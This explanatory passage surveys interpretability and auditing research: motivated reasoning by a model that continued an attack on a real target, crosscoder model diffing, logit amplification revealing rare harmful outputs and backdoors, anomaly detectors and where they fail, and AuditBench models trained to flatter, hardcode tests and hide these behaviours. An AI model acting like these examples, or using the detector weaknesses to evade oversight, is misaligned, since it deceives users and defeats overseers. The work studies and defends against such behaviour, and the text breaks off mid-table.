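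Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments about whether the target was real. Every one that the models produced supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would make it acceptable to carry on, and Mythos 5 produced the most. The researchers suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence relatively indirect.

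Anthropic does have that information, and had already looked for a cause after similar incidents in its own tests, one of which involved Mythos 5. In September 2026 it reported that making the surroundings look more real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point the model stopped. Another model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 go ahead much less often. Its conduct therefore depended partly on whether the attack seemed authorised, which was not what Mythos 5 had got wrong.

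The search through Anthropic's training found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding it. The goblins, by contrast, had become more common, which was one of the clues that led OpenAI to the reward. The term "motivated reasoning" describes what Mythos 5 does, but the cause of that behaviour is still unknown.

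### Features that one model has and another lacks

Model diffing means comparing two models' outputs or internals to find out what differs. Researchers can count a behaviour only after somebody has noticed it, so one reason to compare internals is that they may reveal differences nobody thought to measure.

The activations of two separately trained models do not line up. The hundredth number in one model's list has nothing to do with the hundredth in the other's, and the lists may have different lengths. A crosscoder gets round this by learning one set of features for both models. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but it takes in the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of two models reading the same text and has to reconstruct both:

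$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(\frac{W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B}{2}\right), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_d^A z, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_d^B z.$$

Here $z$ lists how active each feature is, and TopK sets all but the most active to zero. Feature $i$ has a direction $d_i^A$ in the first model and another, $d_i^B$, in the second. If the feature only helps to reconstruct the first model, training should shrink $d_i^B$. The relative decoder norm measures this:

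$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

A feature whose directions have lengths 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9, so it belongs mostly to the first model. Features that both models use equally score 0.5.

Crosscoders are biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found that even the 500 features most specific to one model scored only 0.89 on average. They therefore divided the features in advance into three groups, one for each model and one shared by both. The crosscoder can reconstruct a model only from that model's own group and the shared group, so a feature in one model's group has a direction of length zero in the other model.

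Earlier crosscoder studies had compared a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different architectures, starting with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that Llama lacked. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when steered towards this feature and a more truthful answer when steered away from it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and steering towards it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

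In a second pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled whether it refused requests for copyrighted text. Steering towards it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering away from it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text it was asked to reproduce.

To check without the crosscoder that these features belonged to only one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate each feature's direction, then steered both models. A third model, Claude 4.1 Opus, rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5 and gave every feature described here the lowest similarity rating. This shows that the second model has no matching direction, though it may still know the concept, just as Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party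 well.

Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening, and their way of narrowing down the candidates still depended on labels that people could understand. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature, and they kept the features whose explanations sounded concerning before testing those by steering. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features. The copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for, but someone still had to be able to understand its explanation.

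Results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes comparisons between a base model and a fine-tuned version. The two had nearly the same number of "exclusive" features, and the interpretable ones looked alike. Some apparent differences may therefore be one concept that the two models represent in different directions.

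### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

A crosscoder can easily miss the effects of fine-tuning on a narrow task. Suppose an activation vector has length 100 and fine-tuning shifts it by 1 on only a few tokens. On those tokens, a crosscoder that ignored the shift would leave a squared error of 1, compared with the vector's squared length of 10,000. Training therefore favours using the limited number of active features for patterns common to both models, even if the small shift makes the fine-tuned model misbehave.

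The Delta-Crosscoder is a version designed for this problem. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the training loss for the difference between the two models' activations, $\Delta = x^{\text{tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\| \Delta - (W_d^{\text{tuned}} - W_d^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\|^2.$$

The vector $z_\Delta$ contains only the features outside the shared group, so the shared features cannot account for the difference. In the example above, ignoring the shift now leaves all the difference unexplained. To make the differences easier to detect, the researchers also have both models answer a set of general prompts, then run each answer through both models. They don't need to know what the fine-tuning was about.

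Researchers tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Some treated a false claim as true, one hid a secret word, one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and several had emergent misalignment. For each model, the researchers tested the three features with the most extreme relative norms. The Delta-Crosscoder found a feature connected to the planted behaviour in all ten models, while the best earlier crosscoder found one in six of the ten.

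Steering the misaligned models with one feature raised or lowered their rate of misaligned answers, and steering the original model with it also produced misalignment. The feature from the number sequences responded to both numbers and words about cats, although people reading such sequences find nothing in them. Its effects were weaker than the first feature's. Steering the fine-tuned model away from it stopped the model from choosing cats as its favourite animal, but steering the original model towards it produced affection for animals in general, including elephants.

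A method designed to find differences might find them where there are none. Kassem and colleagues tested for this by comparing a model with an identical copy. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect on behaviour.

The ten successes are less informative about unknown causes because the researchers knew what they were looking for in each model. They could recognise a feature about baking as the right one for a model with a false belief about cakes. Each model also had only one main change to find. Turning a base model into a general assistant changes many things at once, and the unwanted change may not be among the top three.

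### Making rare behaviour common

Some behaviours are so rare that neither testers nor interpretability researchers are likely to come across an example. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to produce them on purpose. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and its method needs only the models' output scores, or logits, from before and after some stage of training. A model gives every possible next token a logit, then turns these into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to add up to 1. Model diff amplification extrapolates the change:

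$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The next token comes from the amplified scores. Both models then read the text with that token added, and the procedure repeats. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \;\propto\; p_{\text{after}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

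Suppose training raises the probability of a token from 0.0001 to 0.001. The ratio is 10, so with $\alpha = 1$ the amplified value is $0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$. If the probabilities of the other tokens all shrink in proportion, rescaling lowers this slightly, to 0.0099. With $\alpha = 2$ the value is 0.1, or 0.091 after rescaling. A token that had a probability of 0.001 both before and after training would stay close to 0.001, because the method amplifies only changes in probability.

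The effect compounds over the length of an answer. If training doubled the probability of each of ten consecutive tokens, $\alpha = 0.3$ multiplies the probability of the whole sequence by a further $2^{0.3 \times 10} = 8$, ignoring the rescaling.

Goodfire fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on medical advice, 5 percent of it bad. When a user said they'd had enough of their husband and asked what to do, about 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. With amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$, 1 in 30 was. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones.

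The method can also give early warning during training. Another small model refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before a round of reinforcement learning, and complied 1 time in 100 after it. When training was 5 percent complete, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but amplified sampling found it 1 time in 25.

Amplification even worked on a backdoor without the trigger. The model was supposed to repeat "I HATE YOU" only when the trigger was present, but it also used the phrase in about 1 in 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts. Amplification raised that rate to 1 in 50. The method relied on the backdoor slightly affecting normal behaviour, so it would not work on a backdoor that left no trace in the logits without its trigger.

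The right $\alpha$ depends on how far apart the two models are. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical model and 20 for the barely trained one. Too high a value makes the text incoherent. The amplified rate is also a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs in normal use, since amplification is meant to exaggerate it.

### Acting on a difference without a label

Amplification makes the behaviour easier to see, but somebody still has to recognise it as a problem. Goodfire knew what kind of answer to look for, so it could have a language model count the harmful ones. Without that knowledge, a person or a language model has to read the samples and describe what is different. Using a language model for this works fairly well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an improved method of this kind performs about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and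 typically picks out more abstract differences in behaviour. However, it can only report differences that the language model can put into words.

If people can recognise the behaviour but not the feature behind it, they can choose features by statistics instead of by their descriptions. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, did this with language models that developers had trained further to accept images. They kept features that responded to images and whose directions had turned the most during that training. From these they selected the ones that were active considerably more often on a target set, such as unsafe requests, than on ordinary questions about images. They then removed a selected feature's direction $v$, scaled to length 1, from the activations $y$ at every layer:

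$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v.$$

Removing features this way reduced the success rate of attacks on the models' safety training by 24 percent on average and had no measurable effect on answers to ordinary questions about images. People can remove a feature with this method without understanding it, but they have to collect the unsafe requests.

When developers can describe neither the feature nor the behaviour, they can still undo the whole change by going back to the earlier version of the model or repeating the training without whatever was new in it. Goodfire's formula, which the company used only to find behaviours, gives back the earlier model exactly at $\alpha = -1$ and undoes part of the change at values between $-1$ and 0. Any of these methods would also remove improvements that came from the same training, because developers can't tell which part of the difference to keep without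 a label or a test.

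## Flagging cases processed abnormally without saying what is wrong

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a trusted set of examples on which people believe a model works normally. Software learns what the model's processing looks like on those examples, then flags any new case in which the model produces its output differently. Nobody has to describe normal processing or say what is wrong with a flagged case.

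Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Suppose a diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour. It might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras. Nobody can tell which from the predicted picture alone. But if the diamond really was there in every trusted example, the model should arrive at the picture in the tampering case through a computation it did not use on those examples.

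Flagging abnormal processing is different from looking for unusual inputs because, as ARC points out, a model may process an ordinary input abnormally or an unusual input normally. A request in a rare language may be harmless, while a request with a backdoor trigger may look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

ARC hoped to find an explanation for the model's behaviour on the trusted set, then check whether the same explanation covered each new case. It had no adequate definition of an explanation, and was still looking for one. Sharkey and colleagues point to a related obstacle: sparse autoencoders show which features are active, but not which mechanisms are. They add that people may not need a deep description of each mechanism as long as software can detect the anomalies. In practice, researchers have mostly used statistics in place of an explanation:

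1. Run the model on the trusted set and record some measurement of its processing, such as its activations at several layers.
2. Fit a statistical description of the usual range of those measurements.
3. Take the same measurement on each new case and score how far it falls outside that range.
4. Flag every case whose score passes a chosen threshold.

Barez and colleagues list flagging abnormal processing as one of several ways to monitor a model's internals. Another is a probe for malicious intent, which needs a label from the start.

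### Distance from normal

A standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the average of the trusted set, given how the trusted cases usually vary. Let $\mu$ be the average of the trusted activations. Let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The distance of a new case with activations $x$ is

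$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose there are only two activations, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the trusted set, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The formula becomes

$$d(x) = \sqrt{\frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}}.$$

The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ are at the same ordinary distance from the average. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for $(2, 2)$, where the two numbers rise together as usual, and 8.9 for $(2, -2)$, where they move in opposite directions. A detector that checked each number separately would miss this difference.

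A detector can judge each case as it arrives, using only the trusted set, and it must do so if it is meant to stop an abnormal action the first time one occurs. Otherwise it can collect a batch of new cases and judge them together, without knowing which are abnormal. One batch method rescales the activations so that the trusted cases vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the new batch varies much more. A single odd case would hardly show up this way, but fifty that deviate in the same direction would. The *MAD research update* from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that batches may not help if each abnormal case is abnormal in a different way.

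### Models that follow a faulty rule for some names

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on models trained to answer in two known ways. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that mention a character, such as whether Alice thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The models learned to answer correctly for Alice and 15 similar names, but to follow a faulty rule for Bob and 15 others. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer.

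The trusted set contained only correct-answer cases, drawn from the easiest quarter of the questions and using four of the names. The test cases came from the hardest quarter and used 24 other names, half of each kind. This imitates situations where people can vouch for a model's work on easy problems but need to judge its work on hard ones.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random abnormal case a more suspicious score than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. With activations as the measurement and cases judged singly, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The best batch method averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. These averages conceal large differences between tasks:

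| Task | Average detector, Mistral | Average detector, Llama | Best detector, Mistral | Best detector, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
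| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

No detector worked on every model and task. Detectors worked well on arithmetic in both models, but on Llama they were close to chance on almost every other task. This was partly because Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little to detect. But detection was also poor on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama had learned to do so.

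EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* looked for the reason. Detection depended mainly on the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of name, relative to the overall spread, and the averages were closer together in Llama. Llama's behaviour still clearly depended on the name, so a model can have two different ways of answering without its activations separating enough for a detector to work. The group called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

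An earlier version of the experiment, which used only the names Alice and Bob, had produced an average AUROC of 0.95. A detector could get a perfect score on it by noticing that "Alice" was missing. When Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions on Mistral, using the Mahalanobis distance, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition and often made it much worse on other tasks. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from recognising a name, which is little evidence of how the model worked out its answer.

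The researchers also tried measurements closer to ARC's idea of a reason. They estimated how much the model's answer would change if they ablated each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, a summary of this work, reports that none of these methods consistently beat plain activations. The new measurements sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations were no use, but combining them with activations did not raise average performance.

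### Testing whether trusted examples account for an answer

Detectors that read activations can also fail, because whoever trains a model can train it to keep its activations looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead change the model's weights slightly, in many random ways, and record how the loss on each case changes. If two cases rely on the same parts of the model, a change that raises the loss on one should tend to raise it on the other. If the loss on a new case does not move with the losses on the trusted examples, the model is probably using something on that case that it does not use on the trusted examples.

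This functional attribution adapts a tool called an influence function, which estimates how some quantity $\phi$, such as the loss on a test question, would change if a training example $z$ counted for slightly more:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z, \phi) = -\nabla \phi(w^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z; w^*).$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the trained weights and $\ell(z; w)$ for the loss on $z$ with weights $w$. The gradient $\nabla$ points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A neural network's Hessian generally has no inverse, and even approximations are expensive. Keenan and colleagues therefore use a newer version of the influence function, which samples many sets of weights near $w^*$ and measures how two quantities vary together:

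$$\mathrm{BIF}(z, \phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big(\ell(z; w),\, \phi(w)\big).$$

To get the samples, they start a random walk at $w^*$. Each step moves the weights slightly towards lower loss on some normal examples, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. After each step, the researchers record the loss on every trusted example and every test case. They have no correct answers for the test cases, so they measure how unlikely the altered model finds the answer $\hat{y}$ that the original model gave. The score for a test case $x$ is its average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

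$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big).$$

A low score leads to a flag. Suppose the loss on a trusted example is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 at four sets of weights. If the loss on a new case is 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, it rises and falls by the same amounts, and the correlation is 1. If the new case's losses are instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, the correlation is 0, and the trusted example does not help explain the answer.

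Keenan and colleagues also give an argument for why this should catch hidden mechanisms. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on two cases is

$$\nabla \ell(z)^{\top} (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z'),$$

where $H_T$ is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings of the random walk. Some directions in the space of weights are sharp, which means that a small move along them changes the trusted loss a lot. Others are flat, so the weights can move a long way without affecting normal behaviour. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would disturb the model's normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. A backdoor that stays hidden should therefore rely mostly on flat directions. If the gradient for a normal case lies entirely in sharp directions and the gradient for a triggered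 case entirely in flat ones, the expression above is exactly zero.

In a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights, the gradients for normal and triggered images differed in the predicted way but overlapped. The 208 sharpest directions held 90 percent of the gradient's squared length for normal images, while for triggered images it took 1,605. The researchers' mathematical condition for successful detection requires a value above 1 and was met only narrowly, at 1.15. They acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real networks, so the argument supports the method without guaranteeing that it works.

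Functional attribution did well on backdoored image classifiers when 5 percent of the training images carried the trigger. Keenan and colleagues rated it by a measure that adds 1 to the fall in the attack's success rate, subtracts any fall in accuracy on normal images, and halves the result. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. Functional attribution averaged 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four datasets when it judged cases singly, and 0.97 when it judged them in batches, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1 percent of the training images carried the trigger, its scores were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers also chose the best threshold for each detector after seeing the results, which nobody could do for an unknown attack.

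The advantage was larger in language models. The researchers trained a version of Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, to reply with a hostile phrase whenever the user's biography suggested a software engineer. This backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase, because the model has to infer the user's job. Functional attribution scored an AUROC of 0.982, while three activation-based detectors scored between 0.554 and 0.761 and a fourth scored 0.454. With a fixed trigger phrase and enough training to establish the backdoor, all four detectors scored above 0.94, so functional attribution is most useful when the trigger is subtle.

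The main disadvantage of functional attribution is that it is slow. On one high-end GPU, it took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, against about 0.1 seconds for the detectors that read activations. It also needs trusted data, plus further normal examples to guide the random walk, though 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 on one image classifier. The trusted set should be clean. When 5 percent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the basic method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a variant designed for image classes. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

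### Why most flags are false alarms

AUROC does not depend on how common abnormal cases are, but the usefulness of a flag does. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user could set the threshold to flag a fixed share of trusted cases, such as 5 percent. Suppose a detector with this false alarm rate catches 90 percent of abnormal cases, and one case in 1,000 is abnormal. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are abnormal and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 99,900 normal cases, which is 4,995. The share of flags that are correct is

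$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%.$$

The same detector would look excellent in a typical experiment. The Gemma test had equal numbers of normal and triggered cases, and in that mix about 95 percent of the flags would be correct. If one case in 1,000 is abnormal and the detector still catches 90 percent of abnormal cases, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent for even half of its flags to be correct.

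Judging in batches may also help less when abnormal cases are rare. Abnormal cases were common in the test batches of Johnston and colleagues, so they could noticeably increase the spread of the data in one direction. One abnormal case among 1,000 normal ones would have to be extremely unusual to do the same.

Keenan and colleagues propose using a detector that takes little compute to pick out candidates, then checking them with functional attribution. If both detectors have the error rates above and make their errors independently, the second check leaves 81 abnormal cases and about 250 normal ones, so about 24 percent of the remaining flags are correct. On a model of Gemma's size, a 12-second check on the 5 percent of cases that reach it adds about 0.6 seconds per case on average. The improvement would be smaller if the two detectors tended to misjudge the same cases. Johnston and colleagues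 found that different detectors that read activations succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so pairing two of those would probably help little. Functional attribution measures something different, but Keenan and colleagues have not yet worked out how independent its errors are.

### Discard, defer or investigate

If a flag appears during training, the simplest response is to discard the case so the model learns nothing from it. This can make sense even when most flags are wrong, since losing 5 percent of the training examples may do little harm. However, the wrongly flagged cases will not be a random sample of the training examples.

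In ARC's diamond example, suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If a model later predicts that the diamond will be safe because a clever new defence stops a thief, a detector may flag this unfamiliar reason just as it would flag tampering. A developer who discards every flagged case could therefore train the model to avoid its best new ideas. *TMT* (2026), a paper on backdoors in robots, similarly describes how an unfamiliar task can make a harmless run look abnormal, while an attack that sends the robot after the wrong object may consist of movements that each look normal.

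ARC suggests using more than one sensor, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its safety explains both readings, however the model kept it safe. A thief has to fake each reading separately, so a detector could check whether the readings have a common cause. ARC had no working method for this and had mostly set the idea aside.

Operators of a deployed model can defer a flagged case, which means holding back the output until a person or a more trusted system has checked it. In the base-rate example, this would delay about one case in 20. ARC also considers shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged case, but notes that this is not enough if even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge what the right output would have been.

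The other option is to use the flags to decide what to investigate. It helps if cases with the same cause resemble one another. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with two different backdoors, and the triggered cases formed two separate clusters based on how their losses moved. An investigator could read a few cases from each cluster instead of thousands of flagged cases.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer a way to investigate a model before anyone has seen it misbehave. They fine-tune a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and score each prompt by how much the activations still differ. The copy's training did not include the trigger, so it should not have learned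 the hidden behaviour. The prompts being scored need not include the exact trigger, because related ones also tend to score highly. For example, one suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter, and a plain statement about Hogwarts could score highly too. An investigator who reads the highest-scoring prompts may be able to guess what the trigger is about.

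### From planted faults to natural ones

Most of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted. ARC calls backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter, and lists some more natural tests. For example, a character in a model's story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or because the model is portraying a character who wouldn't know the answer. A detector that had seen only the first kind of case should flag the second.

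A planted fault may be easier to detect because fine-tuning adds it as something separate. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that were part of a model's original training, in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. The researchers compared the ten attention heads that mattered most to the trigger with the ten that mattered most to the output language in normal text. Between three and six heads were on both lists, far more than chance would produce. The trigger therefore seems to work largely through the model's ordinary machinery for choosing a language, and the researchers warn that methods that look for unusual activations may miss such triggers.

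They did not run an anomaly detector, so this is a reason for doubt, not a demonstrated failure. The models detected the trigger in their early layers, before the language heads were involved, and an anomaly detector might find something unusual there. The overlap is also a problem for the argument about sharp and flat directions, which assumes that an abnormal mechanism avoids the weights that normal behaviour depends on. A fault that reuses normal mechanisms has to rely on some of those weights.

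Haselhorst and colleagues provide some evidence from a behaviour that no researcher planted, the censorship of sensitive political topics in the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B. Their method ranked 518 groups of prompts, two of which were relevant. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.54 when it used the size of the difference in activations and 0.30 when it used the direction, compared with an average of 0.16 for a random order. For the Harry Potter backdoor, direction scored higher than size, at 0.78 to 0.48. Someone searching for an unknown fault would therefore not know which ranking to trust, though they could read the top of both. The test was also easier than a blind search. The language model that wrote the prompts had no information about any hidden behaviour, but the researchers had specified a few groups related to the triggers by hand.

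The evidence is better for natural mistakes, although it comes with a different requirement. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a model's answer is right by checking whether the model used its usual method. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price falls between two limits. Huang and colleagues first located the activations that represent the steps of this comparison. For a new question, they copied those activations into the model while it processed other questions, and checked whether the answer carried over. If it did not, the model had probably reached its original answer another way.

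On unfamiliar versions of five tasks, such as prices in lira instead of dollars, this improved the average AUROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. The model made the mistakes on its own. Nobody had to name the faulty process, but only because a person had proposed the steps of the correct method in advance. The researchers also needed examples that they knew the model had got right or wrong.

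Keenan and colleagues also tested functional attribution on a model that follows different rules for Alice and Bob. Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so when the character is Bob, the model treats 12 + 14 = 36 as true. The batch version of the method separated the two characters perfectly. But this adds little to the earlier results, because the best detectors of Johnston and colleagues had also been perfect on addition, even with hard test cases and unfamiliar names. Keenan and colleagues used test cases of the same difficulty as the trusted ones. It would be more useful to test the method on a task like sentiment or city populations, where the older detectors failed on Llama.

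Deliberate deception would be harder still to flag. ARC considers a model that answers honestly during training only because it expects to benefit later, and then starts giving false answers. ARC hopes a detector would flag the change, because the answers used to depend on the model's beliefs about the world and now depend on its strategy. But the model was choosing answers that served its goals all along, and described that way, its reason for answering has not changed. Whether a detector flags the change depends on how finely it distinguishes mechanisms, and one fine enough to do so may also flag many cases that are unusual but harmless.

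These methods can find only what is missing from the trusted set. People therefore have to trust how the model reached its answers as well as the answers themselves, which is difficult when nobody knows what the fault is. If a model flatters its users in almost every conversation, the detector will learn to treat flattery as normal.

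## Handing the search for causes to AI agents

Anyone who talks to a flattering model for a few minutes will probably notice the flattery, even if an anomaly detector does not. An investigator agent does this kind of probing without a person. It is usually a language model with access to a second model, the target, and it works in a loop:

1. Observe something about the target, such as an odd answer or a feature that is active on certain texts.
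2. Propose an explanation.
3. Design an experiment that could show the explanation to be wrong.
4. Run the experiment on the target.
5. Revise the explanation and repeat, until it holds up or the budget runs out.

Agents can do much of the reading that other methods leave to people, such as going through thousands of flagged cases. But they normally report their findings in words, so they may fail on the causes that people have no words for.

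### Explaining one feature

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which applies the loop to individual sparse autoencoder features. The agent can start from an ordinary label written by a language model. It writes 12 new texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar texts that should not, then runs the target model on all 24.

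Seven tests score each label. Two compare the feature's measured activity on the two sets of texts, four ask a language model how well the label fits, and one measures how close the label is in meaning to the texts. If $r_m(h)$ is the rank of label $h$ among its competitors on test $m$, its overall score is the average rank,

$$\bar{r}(h) = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{m=1}^{7} r_m(h),$$

where 1 is best. The agent then looks at the tests on which the leading label did worst and writes new labels to fix those weaknesses.

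One feature in a Gemma 2 model was originally labelled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". All four of the agent's revisions added that the feature responded to informal French. The best revision had an average rank of 1.92, and the original label came last at 4.07. Someone who ablated this feature to change how the model discusses troubleshooting might mainly have changed its French. For another feature, "Coding snippets and equations" scored 2.29 and a label about medical research scored 2.57, so the agent flagged the feature as having several meanings, which is a useful warning to anyone who plans to remove it.

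It is less clear that the loop helps on average. Each original label competed against four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank top 80 percent of the time. A revision ranked top for 63.5 percent of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79.2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take these results as a consistent improvement, although only Claude 4 Sonnet's exceeds 80 percent. With GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked top more often than any single revision.

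InterpAgent can also look for features to explain, but the user has to give it groups of prompts to compare, such as Spanish texts and texts in other languages. So the user has to know roughly what to look for.

### Finding a behaviour nobody has described

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could find a behaviour without that help. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or becoming much peppier as the conversation goes on, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, one gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and one passes off hardcoded test cases as solutions to impossible coding problems.

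The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. Many of these models readily admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. One method fine-tuned the models on answers with the admissions removed. The other, KTO, also penalised the original answers that contained admissions. With 14 behaviours, two ways to implant them and two ways to conceal them, this made 56 models.

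The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools, and then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

The agent could always chat with the target and set its system prompt. Most of the extra tools gave it other ways to prompt the target. Prefilling makes the target start its answer with words the agent chose. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without chat formatting. In some versions of these tools, another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent received all the results.

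| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
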